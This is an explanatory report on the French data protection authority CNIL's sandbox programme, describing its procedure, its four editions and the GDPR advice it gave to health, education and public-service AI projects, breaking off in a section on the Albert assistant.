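# The CNIL sandbox for AI and data projects in France

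## What is the CNIL sandbox, and how does a project go through it?

The CNIL sandbox is a programme in which France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), gives selected projects several months of legal and technical advice on complying with data protection law. Each edition has a theme. The CNIL invites applications, picks three to five projects, works with them while they are still designing their product, and then publishes a summary of its main recommendations for others in the field. It has launched four editions since 2021, on digital health, education technology, artificial intelligence in public services, and the economy of older people (in French, "silver économie"). The EU's AI Act now requires sandboxes for AI systems by 2 August 2027, so the French experience is of interest beyond France.

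### The CNIL and the law it applies

A law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL as an independent public authority. It both advises organisations and enforces the rules, so an organisation that applies to the sandbox is showing an unfinished product to the body that could later fine it. As an adviser, the CNIL answers questions from companies and public bodies, writes guidance and gives the government opinions on draft laws. As an enforcer, it handles complaints, carries out inspections, issues orders and imposes fines. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) reports that, with 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million, the authority dealt with 1,351 requests for advice in 2025, carried out 323 inspections and imposed 83 sanctions, including fines of about €487 million.

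Most of the relevant law is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. A few of its ideas come up in every edition of the sandbox.

Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. In a presentation on health data, Cabanes and de Fallois include pieces of anonymous information that identify a person only when combined. A file may therefore still fall under the law after its names are removed. Under the GDPR, processing means any operation on personal data, including storage.

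The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it is legally responsible for that use. A contract cannot settle which organisation is the controller. As the CNIL reminded organisations in June 2025, that depends on who actually decides what and who carries it out. A supplier that acts only on the controller's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties. For each purpose, the controller needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases, such as the person's consent or a task in the public interest. Under the principle of data minimisation, it must also use only the data that the purpose requires.

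Data protection by design is the duty to build all this into a product from the start. For high-risk uses, the controller must also write an impact assessment, which describes the risks to people and the measures to reduce them. The design duty explains the sandbox's timing, because advice on what data to collect or where to store them is most useful while the team can still change its plans.

### Why the CNIL says it is "not a regulatory sandbox"

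The term "sandbox" comes from financial regulation. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a scheme in which firms could try new products on real customers, for a limited time and under supervision. The authority could waive or modify its own rules for a firm if they would have prevented a trial. Regulators in other fields borrowed the idea. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, chose ten projects from 64 applications for its first sandbox, according to WiredGov's *ICO announces first 10 projects for data protection sandbox* (2019).

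The CNIL calls its programme a sandbox, but it does not waive any legal requirements for the projects it selects. In its call for projects on AI in public services, the CNIL (2023) wrote that the programme "is not a regulatory sandbox", because personal data law does not allow anyone to lift legal constraints, even temporarily. A financial regulator can relax a rule that it wrote itself, but the GDPR is EU legislation, and national authorities have no power under it to suspend its protections for the people whose data is used in a trial. A selected project must comply in full from the first day it handles real data, like any competitor outside the programme.

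The support also leads to no attestation of compliance, and the organisation remains entirely responsible for complying, as the CNIL (2022) explained in its press kit on the health edition. The support covers one project and none of the organisation's other activities. The CNIL added that the experiment did not affect anyone's rights, since it took only projects that were not yet in operation. That is a fair point about the support period, but whether the finished product respects people's rights depends on how the project uses the advice.

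Projects may still worry that joining the sandbox could expose them to fines. For the health edition, the AI news site ActuIA reported that the CNIL's inspectors would not know which projects were taking part and would have no access to the files afterwards. The first part of this assurance is hard to take literally, because the same article names the chosen projects. The second part matters more, because it would keep what a project tells the advisers out of any later inspection. Neither the 2023 call nor the 2024 application file contains the assurance, so it is unclear whether it still holds. The CNIL's general charter on its support for professionals, from February 2021, deals with the confidentiality of such exchanges.

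### How an application proceeds

The application file for the fourth edition, the CNIL's *Bac à sable Silver économie (économie des seniors)*, describes the procedure in the most detail. Candidates had until 31 December 2024 to apply. They wrote to a dedicated address, received a link to a secure platform and uploaded a dossier of about 5 to 10 pages, with optional annexes.

In the dossier, the applicant describes its organisation and project, the progress made so far, the technology and the people involved. Companies add a business plan for 2024 to 2026. The applicant also describes the privacy risks it has identified and the resources it will commit to the programme. It then lists its legal or technical difficulties and marks those where the CNIL's help would matter most.

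The CNIL judges the dossiers on four criteria:

- The project must serve the public interest and help to improve a public service. (This wording seems to be a leftover from the previous edition, on public services, as the 2024 call was open to companies too.)
- The applicant must be committed to GDPR compliance. The CNIL prefers teams that have already thought about the subject, mean to follow its recommendations and have the means to do so.
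- The project must still be in design, with no economic or technical choices that the team cannot undo, yet mature enough for the team to have a clear idea of how the product will work.
- The project must be of interest for data protection, ideally because it raises a new or important legal question or would help to settle a technical choice.

The CNIL's selection criteria have changed slightly. In 2021 they were innovation, public benefit, interest for data protection and commitment. In the 2022 education call, a criterion about the design stage replaced innovation, according to a summary by CASD, a French centre for secure data access.

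These criteria suit a programme meant to produce useful precedents, but they also shape its results. Teams with routine questions are unlikely to be selected, however much they need help, and so are teams that have given no thought to the GDPR. The selected projects are therefore a poor sample of French innovators, and some might have complied well without the sandbox. The CNIL also gives lower priority to, but does not exclude, subjects on which it has recently taken a position, such as "augmented" cameras, whose software analyses the images automatically.

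CNIL staff first shortlist about ten applications. They contact each shortlisted applicant for a preliminary interview, and the applicant then presents the project to a selection committee and answers its questions. The committee includes outside experts and CNIL managers. According to the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services "sandbox"* (2023), France's national coordinator for AI chaired the committee for the AI edition. The other members were a lawyer, an official from the agency that supports local authorities, two CNIL directors and a CNIL commissioner who is also a computer science researcher.

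The committee only advises; the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, makes the final choice and has some freedom over how many projects to accept. The health call offered three places, according to CASD's *Call for projects* (2021), but she accepted four projects. She did the same in the AI edition, but kept to three in the fourth edition. The CNIL tells every candidate the outcome and may direct some of the unsuccessful ones to its other forms of support.

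### The three phases

The 2023 call divides what follows into three phases. The first, the support itself, lasts six months. The project team and the CNIL's staff start by agreeing on a roadmap of issues to tackle. They also decide how often to meet, whether the team needs training and which workshops to hold.

In the health edition, the CNIL held monthly meetings, visited the projects' sites, and checked and advised on their infrastructure and their legal and technical documents. It also advised the teams on their impact assessments and on applying for the authorisation that some uses of health data require. The timetable was adjusted to suit the projects, with two finishing at the end of 2021 and two continuing until the end of March 2022.

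In an interview for the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2022*, Caroline Crestani-Befve and Julien Maupetit described how France Université Numérique, a public-interest body with online learning platforms, went through the education edition. They recalled written exchanges and meetings on topics fixed in advance, and help with drafting their impact assessment. They said the CNIL also put them in touch with public research laboratories that could test their technical choices. They compared the experience to having strangers review your code, which is embarrassing at first and then reassuring. The CNIL chose to publish the interview, so it is better evidence of how the work ran than of how satisfied participants were in general.

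The next phase is implementation, in which the CNIL provides a written deliverable and the project puts the recommendations into practice. The call sets no length for this phase and does not provide for an inspection at the end, although the CNIL reported that projects in the health edition demonstrated that they had taken its answers into account.

In the last phase, the CNIL publishes its summary. The recommendations in the summary of the AI edition, *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025), apply as of the date of writing and are based on what the projects told the CNIL. Another organisation can use the same reasoning, but it has to check that its own facts match and that the law has not changed.

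Taking part in the sandbox requires staff time from both the project and the CNIL. A project must provide a technical specialist, someone who knows the product or the trade, and its data protection officer (the person who oversees compliance inside an organisation) or whoever else does that work. It can bring in a law firm or an incubator if it lacks these skills. It must also name a contact point and be available for regular meetings and workshops. Neither the 2023 call nor the 2024 file includes an estimate of the hours or days required. The CNIL has little spare capacity. Its AI department, created in 2023, took part in the AI edition and had six people in 2026.

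### The four editions

| Theme | Call | Support | Applicants | Selected | Lighter help | Summary published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital health | February to 2 April 2021 | 2021 to March 2022 | about 60 | 4 | 8 | 28 July 2023 |
| Education technology | closed 25 February 2022 | from 2022 (selection in May) | unknown | 5 | 5 | 28 July 2023 |
| AI in public services | 28 July to 30 September 2023 | six months in 2023–2024 | more than 20 | 4 | 4 | 18 April 2025 |
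| Economy of older people | closed 31 December 2024 | from 2025 (selection in April) | unknown | 3 | 3 | still to come in May 2026 |

The CNIL has published different numbers for two of these figures. Its press kit of May 2022 puts the number of health projects with lighter help at eight in one place and six in another. Eight is more likely, since the annual report for 2022 repeats it and ActuIA names all eight. The CNIL also announced five selected education projects in May 2022, but its *Digital health and EdTech* (2023), which accompanied the published summaries, lists only four.

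The first edition had about fifteen applicants for each place, compared with five or six in the third. But fewer organisations were eligible for the third, because private firms could apply only with a public partner or to meet a need that several public bodies had identified.

The summaries come out slowly. Health innovators outside the programme waited sixteen months for them after support for the last project ended. In the AI edition, support lasted six months, but the CNIL announced the results in *Artificial intelligence and public services* (2025) more than sixteen months after the selection.

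The CNIL held one sandbox call in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, but the selections were further apart. There were about eighteen months between the second and the third, and sixteen between the third and the fourth, which the CNIL announced on 18 April 2025. There is no sign of a fifth edition. The annual report of May 2026 still calls the older-people edition the "new" sandbox. The CNIL's plans for 2026, as described in Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, include no sandbox, but they mainly concern guidance and consultations, so a new call might not appear there anyway.

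### Other ways to get the CNIL's advice

The "lighter help" in the table goes to applicants who were not selected but whose projects interested the CNIL. In the health edition, it meant a single tailored meeting. In the AI edition, the CNIL promised legal and technical support without saying how much.

In 2023, the CNIL began a separate programme called "strengthened support" (*accompagnement renforcé*), a phrase it had earlier used for the sandbox itself. Denis (2024) counted the two as distinct new programmes in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, her written answers to a parliamentary committee. When presenting its work for 2023, the CNIL said strengthened support was for digital companies with strong economic or innovation potential. Like the sandbox, it lasts several months, but the company does not have to fit a yearly theme. The 2022 plan was to offer quick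 legal and technical answers, a review of whether the company's data processing complies with the law, and awareness sessions for staff and managers.

Most organisations that want the CNIL's advice send it a question. In 2025, the CNIL handled 1,351 requests for advice and had six projects in its sandbox, three of them with full support. None of these routes ends in formal permission. Where the law requires permission, as it does for some uses of health data, the organisation must apply for an authorisation, which the CNIL can refuse.

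## What did the health, education and older-people editions produce?

The health and education editions led to published advice on eight projects, and two of the health projects later received official authorisation for databases of patient records. The older-people edition has no public results yet. It is unclear what became of most of the products, and nobody seems to have measured how much difference the CNIL's help made.

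### Health: AI training across hospitals, and two databases

The CNIL supported four projects in the 2021 health edition:

- Lille University Hospital and Magnet, a team at the French computer science institute Inria, wanted to train AI models on records held by several hospitals.
- Resilience, a start-up, was developing software to support doctors' decisions in cancer care. It would draw on a database that combined hospital records with data from a mobile app.
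- Clinityx, a research consultancy, planned Magellan, a database for studying groups of patients. Its only source would be the national health data system, which includes reimbursement records.
- The hospital in Arras planned Vertexa, a virtual-reality game to treat minors with eating disorders.

The Lille team wanted to use federated learning to train a model on patient records from several hospitals without the usual step of copying them all to one server. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only intermediate results, which the system combines before the next round of local training. Aurélien Bellet, who works with the university hospitals of Lille, Caen, Amiens and Rouen, describes the method in the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection*.

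Training inside each hospital clearly involves personal data, since it uses patient records. What leaves the hospital is harder to classify, and the GDPR applies to it only if someone could use it to identify a patient.

*Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (De Gasperis, 2025), a legal article with a section on the health edition, reports that the CNIL helped the team classify the data it would export from the hospitals' databases and work out which rules applied. Where the exports were not anonymous, the CNIL helped with a risk assessment and security measures. The result was a training protocol that protected the data at each stage of export and processing.

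So federated learning does not settle the legal question by itself. On the technical side, Bellet calls it part of the solution but often not enough to guarantee confidentiality. Another group of hospitals could work through the same questions in the same order, but De Gasperis's account gives no threshold for an acceptable risk of identifying a patient.

Resilience, a private company, wanted to build a database of patient records partly for its own commercial benefit. De Gasperis reports that the CNIL saw no conflict in principle between a company's commercial interest and the public interest of a medical purpose. The company still had to define its purposes, check where the data came from, keep only what it needed and set a retention period. It also had to inform patients through a web portal and a notice given in person or sent by post. The CNIL accepted that individual notice could be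 waived when the data came from another source and contacting each patient would take disproportionate effort.

The solution to Magellan's retention problem was a "rolling window" of at most five years, with Clinityx deleting or anonymising the oldest data each time new data arrive. Much of the advice on Vertexa was about the headset. The hospital had to check that the supplier's terms did not force patients to open an account with a third party, and that no data would leave the EU. A subcontractor that wanted to reuse the data to improve its algorithms could take only what was strictly necessary, and a new purpose needed new consent.

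### Education: who is responsible for a class app?

*Bac à sable « EdTech »* (2023) covers four projects that the CNIL supported for about seven months to a year from mid-2022. Klassroom's app, Klassly, connects primary school teachers with parents. The education authority for the Rennes area was building MyToutatice, a personal online storage space for pupils and staff. France Université Numérique wanted to analyse and publish data on how people use its online courses. Daylindo was developing a portfolio in which employees could record their skills.

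Klassroom's app, Klassly, handles attendance, homework, messages and photographs of class activities. Klassroom needed to know who the data controller was, and the CNIL's answer depends on who chose the app and what the data are for.

If a municipality buys Klassly for its schools, it chooses the tool after considering factors such as the data collected and the security measures. But the education ministry decides what schools must do, including keeping attendance registers and communicating with parents. The municipality and the ministry are therefore joint controllers, and Klassroom is a processor.

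When a teacher or head signs up without the municipality, perhaps for the free version or with the teacher's own money, the ministry alone is the controller. This is because French primary schools have no legal personality and their staff act as agents of the ministry. The ministry is therefore responsible for an app that it may not know a teacher is using.

Parents can use a single Klassroom account for school, after-school care and private clubs. Klassroom alone decides why these accounts exist, what data they contain and how long to keep them, so it is the sole controller for them, even where the data are the same as in the class records.

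Klassroom also wanted to sell parents a printed book of the year's class photographs. As a processor, it needs the ministry's permission to reuse the pictures, even if parents want the book, and the ministry must first test whether the new use is compatible with the original one. If the ministry agrees, Klassroom becomes the controller for the photo book and must meet all the GDPR's requirements for it. The advice is useful to any school supplier that wants to build a second product from pupils' data, although it does not explain how a national ministry would handle such requests from many small firms.

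In the MyToutatice project, the CNIL and the Rennes school authority considered when adults may look inside a pupil's "digital satchel". They chose the public-interest task as the legal basis for schoolwork and consent for optional functions such as a photo application. The CNIL recommended involving pupils under 15, as well as their parents, in the decision to consent. If someone reports inappropriate content to a teacher, the school authority may not open the pupil's space to check. Only a body with legal power to demand the data, such as investigators with a judicial order, can obtain it. The CNIL also advised the authority to answer pupils' requests to see their own data, while preserving their parents' right to ask on their behalf.

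France Université Numérique wanted to release its data to the public in anonymous form. Its records show which videos learners watched, where they clicked and how they answered tests, so removing names would not be enough. The CNIL recommended several steps:

- Leave out details such as age, sex and place of residence.
- Consider what an attacker could combine with the data, such as the pseudonyms visible in the course forums.
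- Decide what users need to learn before choosing a method. A teacher looking for the hardest part of a lecture needs only the percentage of learners who paused there, not everyone's full record.
- Ask researchers to attack the anonymised data, and keep a contact point for reports of identification after publication.

Learners also had to be informed beforehand, because anonymising personal data is itself a use of those data.

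The CNIL recommended that Daylindo keep records of technical skills in active use for two years, a period it took from an OECD estimate of how long such skills last. For other skills it suggested a longer period, such as five years. These periods were to apply until each industry set its own.

### Older people: a sound detector and two other projects

OSO-AI (2025), one of the three projects selected in April 2025, named the other two as O₂ and Neural Vision but did not describe them. In its announcements of the edition, the CNIL did not name the three projects that received lighter help.

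OSO-AI makes the "Augmented Ear", a sound detector for care institutions. The software listens for falls, calls for help, vomiting and other signs of distress, and alerts carers in real time. It uses no cameras, and residents do not have to wear a device. OSO-AI expected help from the CNIL's AI department. CNIL staff visited the company's offices in Brest in early July 2025 to discuss sound as personal data, the alerts and how carers use the system.

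The GDPR still applies to such a system even though it has no cameras. A microphone in a bedroom can pick up residents, visitors and staff, and a voice can identify the speaker. An alert from a known room may also reveal that a particular resident has fallen or been sick, which is information about their health. Compliance is likely to depend largely on whether the device stores or transmits recordings or only sends an alert, and on how the institution informs the people within earshot.

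The CNIL's answers are not yet public. In August 2026, sixteen months after the selection, the CNIL listed no summary for this edition among its English-language sandbox pages. The AI edition took about as long to go from selection to summary, so the wait was not yet unusual.

### What became of the projects?

Magellan has the clearest record of success. The CNIL authorised its database on 27 January 2022 for ten years. De Gasperis reports that the database then went into operation, and cites two April 2023 decisions in which the CNIL authorised research using it. Resilience received authorisation for its database on 21 April 2022, a few weeks after the health edition ended.

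These decisions show that the projects passed a real legal procedure, but they are weak evidence of what the sandbox added. The CNIL advised the teams on their applications and then ruled on those applications itself. Organisations outside the sandbox also routinely apply for such authorisations, and the CNIL dealt with 576 health authorisation files in 2021. Magellan and Resilience might have succeeded without the sandbox, perhaps more slowly.

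Resilience also has a product in use. France's national health authority (HAS) assessed the company's remote-monitoring device in *RESILIENCE PRO* (2023). Gustave Roussy, a cancer centre near Paris, offers Resilience's remote monitoring to patients and is the data controller. But the sandbox software was for helping doctors decide on treatment, not for monitoring patients at home, so this does not establish that it reached the clinic.

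It is unclear what later happened to the Lille and Arras projects or to the four education projects. The CNIL's summary describes teachers as already signing up for Klassly. If they were, its presence on the market would be weak evidence of the sandbox's effect. A better test would be whether Klassroom changed its contracts, accounts and handling of photographs after the advice.

### Did the advice feed later guidance?

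De Gasperis writes that the health sandbox was followed by a CNIL standard for health databases and a compliance checklist, suggesting that it contributed to both. The dates make this doubtful for the standard. According to a later CNIL decision on another health database (CNIL, 2023), the standard was adopted on 7 October 2021, when the health edition was still running. The first months of support may have influenced the standard, but it cannot have drawn on the finished results.

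The Lille question came up again in later guidance on when an AI model counts as anonymous. The CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025) credits replies to a June 2024 public consultation with informing that work. The Lille project may have prepared the CNIL's staff for the subject, but the similarity of the questions doesn't prove that the project influenced the guidance.

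In education, existing CNIL guidance also shaped some of the sandbox advice, which was partly a way of testing that guidance on real products. The CNIL already recommended that minors be able to exercise their own data rights, and it applied this position to MyToutatice. It also pointed France Université Numérique to its May 2023 recommendation on sharing data through software interfaces.

### Is there any independent evaluation?

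There appears to be no independent evaluation with data on the programme's effects, whether from parliament, public auditors or researchers. The CNIL's evidence is mostly about demand and activity. In the *Rapport annuel 2021*, the CNIL's president called the first edition a success and cited the more than 60 applications. That number shows that organisations want the help, but not whether it improves their products. In May 2022, the CNIL wrote that two health projects had ended successfully, but did not define success.

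De Gasperis's article is the closest thing to an outside assessment. She reviewed the CNIL's health summary and related decisions but did not collect data on outcomes. She judged the edition a "cautious" but successful model, and praised the close cooperation and the refusal to grant legal exemptions. She mainly criticised the summary for leaving out the products' effects on patients and the quality of their outputs. For Resilience, she found nothing on possible bias or on compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. Article 22 is within the CNIL's remit, though the psychological effects of a therapeutic game may be a matter for health authorities.

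Praise from participants cannot show whether the CNIL's advice improved compliance, because the selection criteria favour projects that are already committed to data protection. OSO-AI describes the programme as being for projects "already concerned about privacy". If such a project later complies with the law, the cause could be the CNIL's advice or the project's existing commitment. Participants also have a commercial reason to praise the programme. OSO-AI writes that its place in the sandbox reassures its customers, which are care institutions.

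A fairer comparison would be with applicants who nearly got in. In the health edition, the CNIL interviewed seven projects and took four. An evaluator could compare how long the two groups took to obtain authorisations, what they changed in their designs and whether they later had complaints or data breaches. But with seven projects, one failure could change the result. Some of the three projects the CNIL turned down may also have received lighter help.

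The benefit to other organisations that read the published advice could be larger than the help to the participants. One way to measure it would be to survey hospitals and education companies outside the programme, asking whether they had read the summaries and what they had changed as a result.

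## What did the CNIL tell the AI projects in public services?

In April 2025 the CNIL published its advice to three AI projects. France Travail, the public employment service, learned that it could use a language model to suggest training to jobseekers without breaching the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. The CNIL found a legal basis for a water-saving project in Nantes, but tax secrecy kept the project from some of the data it wanted. The CNIL told RATP, the Paris public transport operator, that a new type of sensor would collect personal data in many places, though RATP had hoped it would collect none. The CNIL had also selected a fourth project, a government assistant called Albert, but published no advice on it.

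### France Travail: does the adviser decide, or the software?

France Travail's tool, "Conseils Personnalisés" (personalised advice), helps advisers search a catalogue of more than 20,000 courses for training that suits a jobseeker. It can also suggest local events such as job fairs. The adviser types a request, and a language model writes suggestions using the catalogue and the jobseeker's file. France Travail compared several models and chose Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, which it installed on its own premises. The CNIL based its advice on that set-up, and warned that using a model hosted on the supplier's systems could expose jobseekers' data.

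The main legal question was whether the tool would make automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids these, with some exceptions, when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CNIL based its reading of these conditions on the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment of December 2023. Schufa is a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the software's answer.

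The CNIL went through the conditions in turn:

- **A decision.** The tool's suggestions influence which courses the adviser offers. The court reads "decision" broadly, so the CNIL thought that a suggestion could count.
- **Solely automated.** This depends on the adviser. If advisers always passed on the first suggestion, for example, the process could count as fully automated. It does not if they make a meaningful contribution after seeing the suggestions.
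- **Significant effects.** The CNIL thought this condition was probably not met. Every jobseeker is offered some training, the tool does not control access to jobs, and the adviser can propose any other course.

Article 22 applies only if all three conditions hold, so the finding on effects is enough to take the tool outside it. That finding is also the most debatable part of the analysis. The CNIL based it partly on the difficulty of measuring how much a suggestion affects someone's return to work. But an effect that is hard to measure can still be large, for instance if a jobseeker never hears of the course that would have led to a job. The CNIL did acknowledge that the suggestions matter to jobseekers, and that they matter more because they come from a public service.

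For advisers to contribute meaningfully, the CNIL wanted suggestions in a clear format they can use. Advisers also need enough training to spot errors, including courses or facts the model has made up, and someone to contact for help. They must have the time and freedom to disagree, without pressure from their workplace, and telling them explicitly that they may ignore a suggestion helps. France Travail planned general AI training, specific support for this tool, and "AI correspondents" to pass information between local offices and headquarters.

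These preparations are sensible, but they do not show what advisers will do on a busy day. France Travail could check how often advisers choose the first suggestion. A high rate may mean that they choose it out of habit, or that it is often the best one. Showing the suggestions in random order to some advisers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Limiting what advisers type

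Advisers can type anything into a prompt, including details of a jobseeker's health or family. The CNIL proposed several ways to limit this, which France Travail could combine:

- Give advisers standard templates. These offer good protection but make the tool less flexible, which removes part of the reason for using generative AI.
- Block certain words with filters or a blacklist.
- Show an alert when an adviser enters a word that suggests personal information.
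- At the very least, display a message on good practice and train advisers to write prompts, with a charter on how to use the tool.

Filters and alerts need software that analyses the text automatically, so they depend on France Travail's technical work. The CNIL accepted that no measure would keep out all personal data while leaving the tool flexible.

The CNIL and France Travail also went through the jobseeker's file item by item and found some data that the tool did not need and that could introduce bias. The CNIL was concerned that the tool might overlook some courses in the catalogue because providers describe them in different formats, so it recommended a common format.

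France Travail could use stored prompts to test the tool's performance and look for bias, but storing them would create another collection of personal data. The CNIL told France Travail that to keep the prompts, it would need a legal basis, a check that auditing is compatible with the original purpose, and a suitable retention period, which the CNIL did not specify.

### Can an organisation use sensitive data to look for bias?

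The teams identified possible sources of bias, including location, gender inferred from names, and sensitive details from a jobseeker's career or private life. The obvious way to check for discrimination is to compare the suggestions that different groups receive, but for some groups this requires data that the GDPR treats as sensitive, such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

The CNIL found that the GDPR gives no exemption from its ban on using sensitive data for the purpose of auditing an AI system. France Travail would have to test with other data that might lead to discrimination, such as place of residence. (Gender is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the ban does not prevent a comparison between men and women.)

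The CNIL expected the AI Act to remove this obstacle in some cases. Article 10 of the original Act let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This was allowed only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and providers had to protect the sensitive data and delete them afterwards. In July 2026, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to extend this exception, still with strict safeguards, to other AI systems and to organisations that use a system as well as those that develop it.

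The extension could matter for a tool like this, which does not clearly fall into a high-risk category. France Travail could now, in principle, test whether jobseekers with health problems get worse suggestions, if it could show that no other data would be enough.

The CNIL reported that the teams reviewed the tool's input data and found no particular risk of discrimination from the planned use. Such a review is weaker evidence than a comparison of the tool's suggestions, because a language model can pick up on combinations of details that look harmless individually.

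### What France Travail has done since

It is unclear whether France Travail ever put Conseils Personnalisés into service, but it has continued to invest in AI. Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the agency's 2025 spending on AI tools, including ChatFT, CoachFT and MatchFT, at nearly €15 million. Unions fear job cuts and want more safeguards.

MatchFT, which identifies people with suitable profiles, seems closest to the sandbox project, but there is no evidence that one developed from the other. According to franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026), the rate of training rose by 17% in six test regions. Knowing whether the software caused the rise would require a comparison with regions that did not use it.

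France Travail, which has more than 6 million registered jobseekers, is also developing a more contentious generative AI tool for checks on them, according to La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026). The digital rights group published a document that it considers proof of this and called for France Travail to withdraw the project immediately.

The CNIL's sandbox advice covers only Conseils Personnalisés, and France Travail could not simply reuse it for such checks. Someone can lose their benefits because of a check, so checks would probably meet Article 22's condition about significant effects. The tool's legality under that article would then depend much more on whether staff really make the decisions.

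### Nantes: a legal basis without the data

Nantes Métropole, the authority for Nantes and the surrounding municipalities, wanted to help households save water. Its project, Ekonom'IA, would compare each household's consumption with that of a similar household and print recommendations on the water bill. Péronne and Baron's slides for a February 2024 conference, *Projet Ekonom-IA* (2024), list the data they hoped to combine, including water bills, the land file and the cadastre (the official property register). An AI system would group customers so that each household had a fair reference point.

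The project had two legal questions to answer about these data: whether Nantes could use them, and whether it could get them.

The CNIL recommended that Nantes Métropole use its public-interest task as the legal basis. Nantes Métropole is responsible for drinking water, and helping customers use less and notice leaks is directly linked to that job. But the customers' contracts did not mention training an algorithm, so Nantes had to check that this new use was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the data.

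The project could not use real data during the CNIL's support because of the second question. Other public bodies held some of the information, and tax secrecy prevented them from sharing it. A legal basis under the GDPR does not override a secrecy rule in another law, so Nantes also needed a provision that allowed the exchange.

The CNIL and Nantes met the bodies that held the data, along with DINUM, the government's central digital directorate. The most promising route was article L. 114-8 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration, which lets administrations exchange data to find out whether someone may be entitled to a benefit or advantage. This was only a lead, and advice on saving water may not count as such an advantage.

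In the meantime, Nantes created a fictitious dataset and used it to test two methods of anonymisation. One method generates synthetic records that imitate the originals. The other, generalisation, makes details less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with an age range. With both methods, the data kept the statistical properties Nantes expected.

The CNIL said that Nantes would have to check these results on real data. A fictitious dataset contains only the patterns that its designers thought to include, while real households can be unusual in ways that identify them. The CNIL uses three tests for anonymity, and gave an example of how real water data might fail each one:

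| Test | What must not be possible | How real water data could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Isolating one person's records | A household has far more children than average |
| Linking | Connecting records about the same person | Very high consumption could come from only one or a few buildings |
| Inference | Deducing information missing from the data | Unusual consumption reflects old plumbing, or an area of second homes |

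The remaining advice was about informing customers. Nantes planned to keep information about Ekonom'IA separate from the water contract and to include a notice with each annual bill. The CNIL approved, and suggested adding a web page, posters in town halls, and videos or animations for people who might struggle with a written notice.

The CNIL also thought that Nantes might be able to deny customers the right to object, under exceptions for important public-interest goals and for statistics. The exception for statistics looks like a poor fit, because the GDPR does not let statistical results support measures about a particular person, and Ekonom'IA would send individual advice. Nantes chose to let customers object anyway.

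Nantes had not deployed Ekonom'IA by March 2025, although it had continued to work on its website notice and the design of the bill. There is no later public sign of the project, or of a solution to the tax secrecy problem.

### RATP: when is a silhouette personal data?

RATP's project, PRIV-IA, used "time-of-flight" sensors. These emit a laser or infrared signal and measure how long it takes to bounce back, whereas an ordinary camera records the light that reaches it. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time. For a person six metres away, the round trip takes about 40 billionths of a second.

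The sensor measures many points this way and turns them into an image that shows people as shapes, generally without recognisable faces. Software can then count people or detect that someone has fallen. The sensor can also ignore everything outside a chosen range, such as 3 to 10 metres.

When the CNIL announced the project in December 2023, it described the technology as a way to ensure that the system retrieved no personal data. Its advice a year later was less favourable. It said that whether data are anonymous depends not only on the sensor but also on where it is, what it is for and what other information the operator has.

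Most of the places where RATP might install the sensors already have security cameras. Someone could identify a person by comparing their silhouette with camera footage from the same place and time. The CNIL concluded that this possibility makes the silhouettes personal data, even if RATP never makes the comparison. RATP would also have a reason to make the comparison, since staff could use the cameras to check whether an alert was genuine.

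Places without cameras raised a different problem, because RATP might want to use the system there to locate an intruder or a vandal and send staff to deal with them. The CNIL considered this indirect identification, relying on a 2007 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities. They had argued that an organisation contradicts itself if it claims people are not identifiable when its purpose is to identify them.

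This is a broad reading of "identify", since a guard can stop a vandal without learning their name. But it fits the purpose of the law, because the person faces the consequences of the data processing either way and has the same interest in being protected from errors.

The sensors still have a legal advantage because they collect less identifying data than ordinary cameras. The CNIL called them a strong measure for data minimisation. Choosing them can help an operator show that its system is necessary and proportionate, although all the other GDPR rules still apply.

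### When does counting passengers count as statistics?

RATP also wanted to measure passenger flow. If such a use counts as statistical, the operator may be able to exclude the right to object, which would be hard to offer to everyone who walks past a sensor.

The CNIL's test is whether the system produces aggregate figures for their own sake or leads to an immediate decision. Counting people in a corridor to plan the station better can qualify, but using the count to send staff to an overcrowded corridor or close a full platform does not. The figures must also be anonymous. Setting a minimum number of people before the system records a count is necessary for this, but rarely enough.

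The CNIL had used a similar idea in its earlier work on "augmented" cameras. In a submission about those cameras, RATP (2023) quoted the CNIL's explanation that any action based on the statistics must affect a different group from the people counted. RATP planned to measure crowding on a metro line by filming each train after it left the station.

The CNIL concluded that some of RATP's planned uses qualified as statistical. It did not publish which ones, so other transport operators have to apply the test themselves. The borderline cases are likely to be those where staff see the figures in real time and can act on them.

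It is unclear whether RATP has since installed the sensors. A court ruling in another case shows that operators may face legal obstacles outside the GDPR. The city of Nice used software on its street cameras to detect cars parked illegally outside schools. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the CNIL's view that this was unlawful, according to the CNIL's annual report for 2025. French law allowed the cameras but not the systematic, automated analysis of their images. The case was about ordinary cameras on public streets, so it does not settle whether time-of-flight sensors in stations are lawful.

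### The missing fourth project and the wait for publication

Albert was a project of DINUM, the directorate that also took part in the talks on the Nantes data. It was meant to use an open language model to help civil servants find information and draft replies to the public. The CNIL mentioned a planned trial in the "France services" offices, where staff help people with paperwork and online services.

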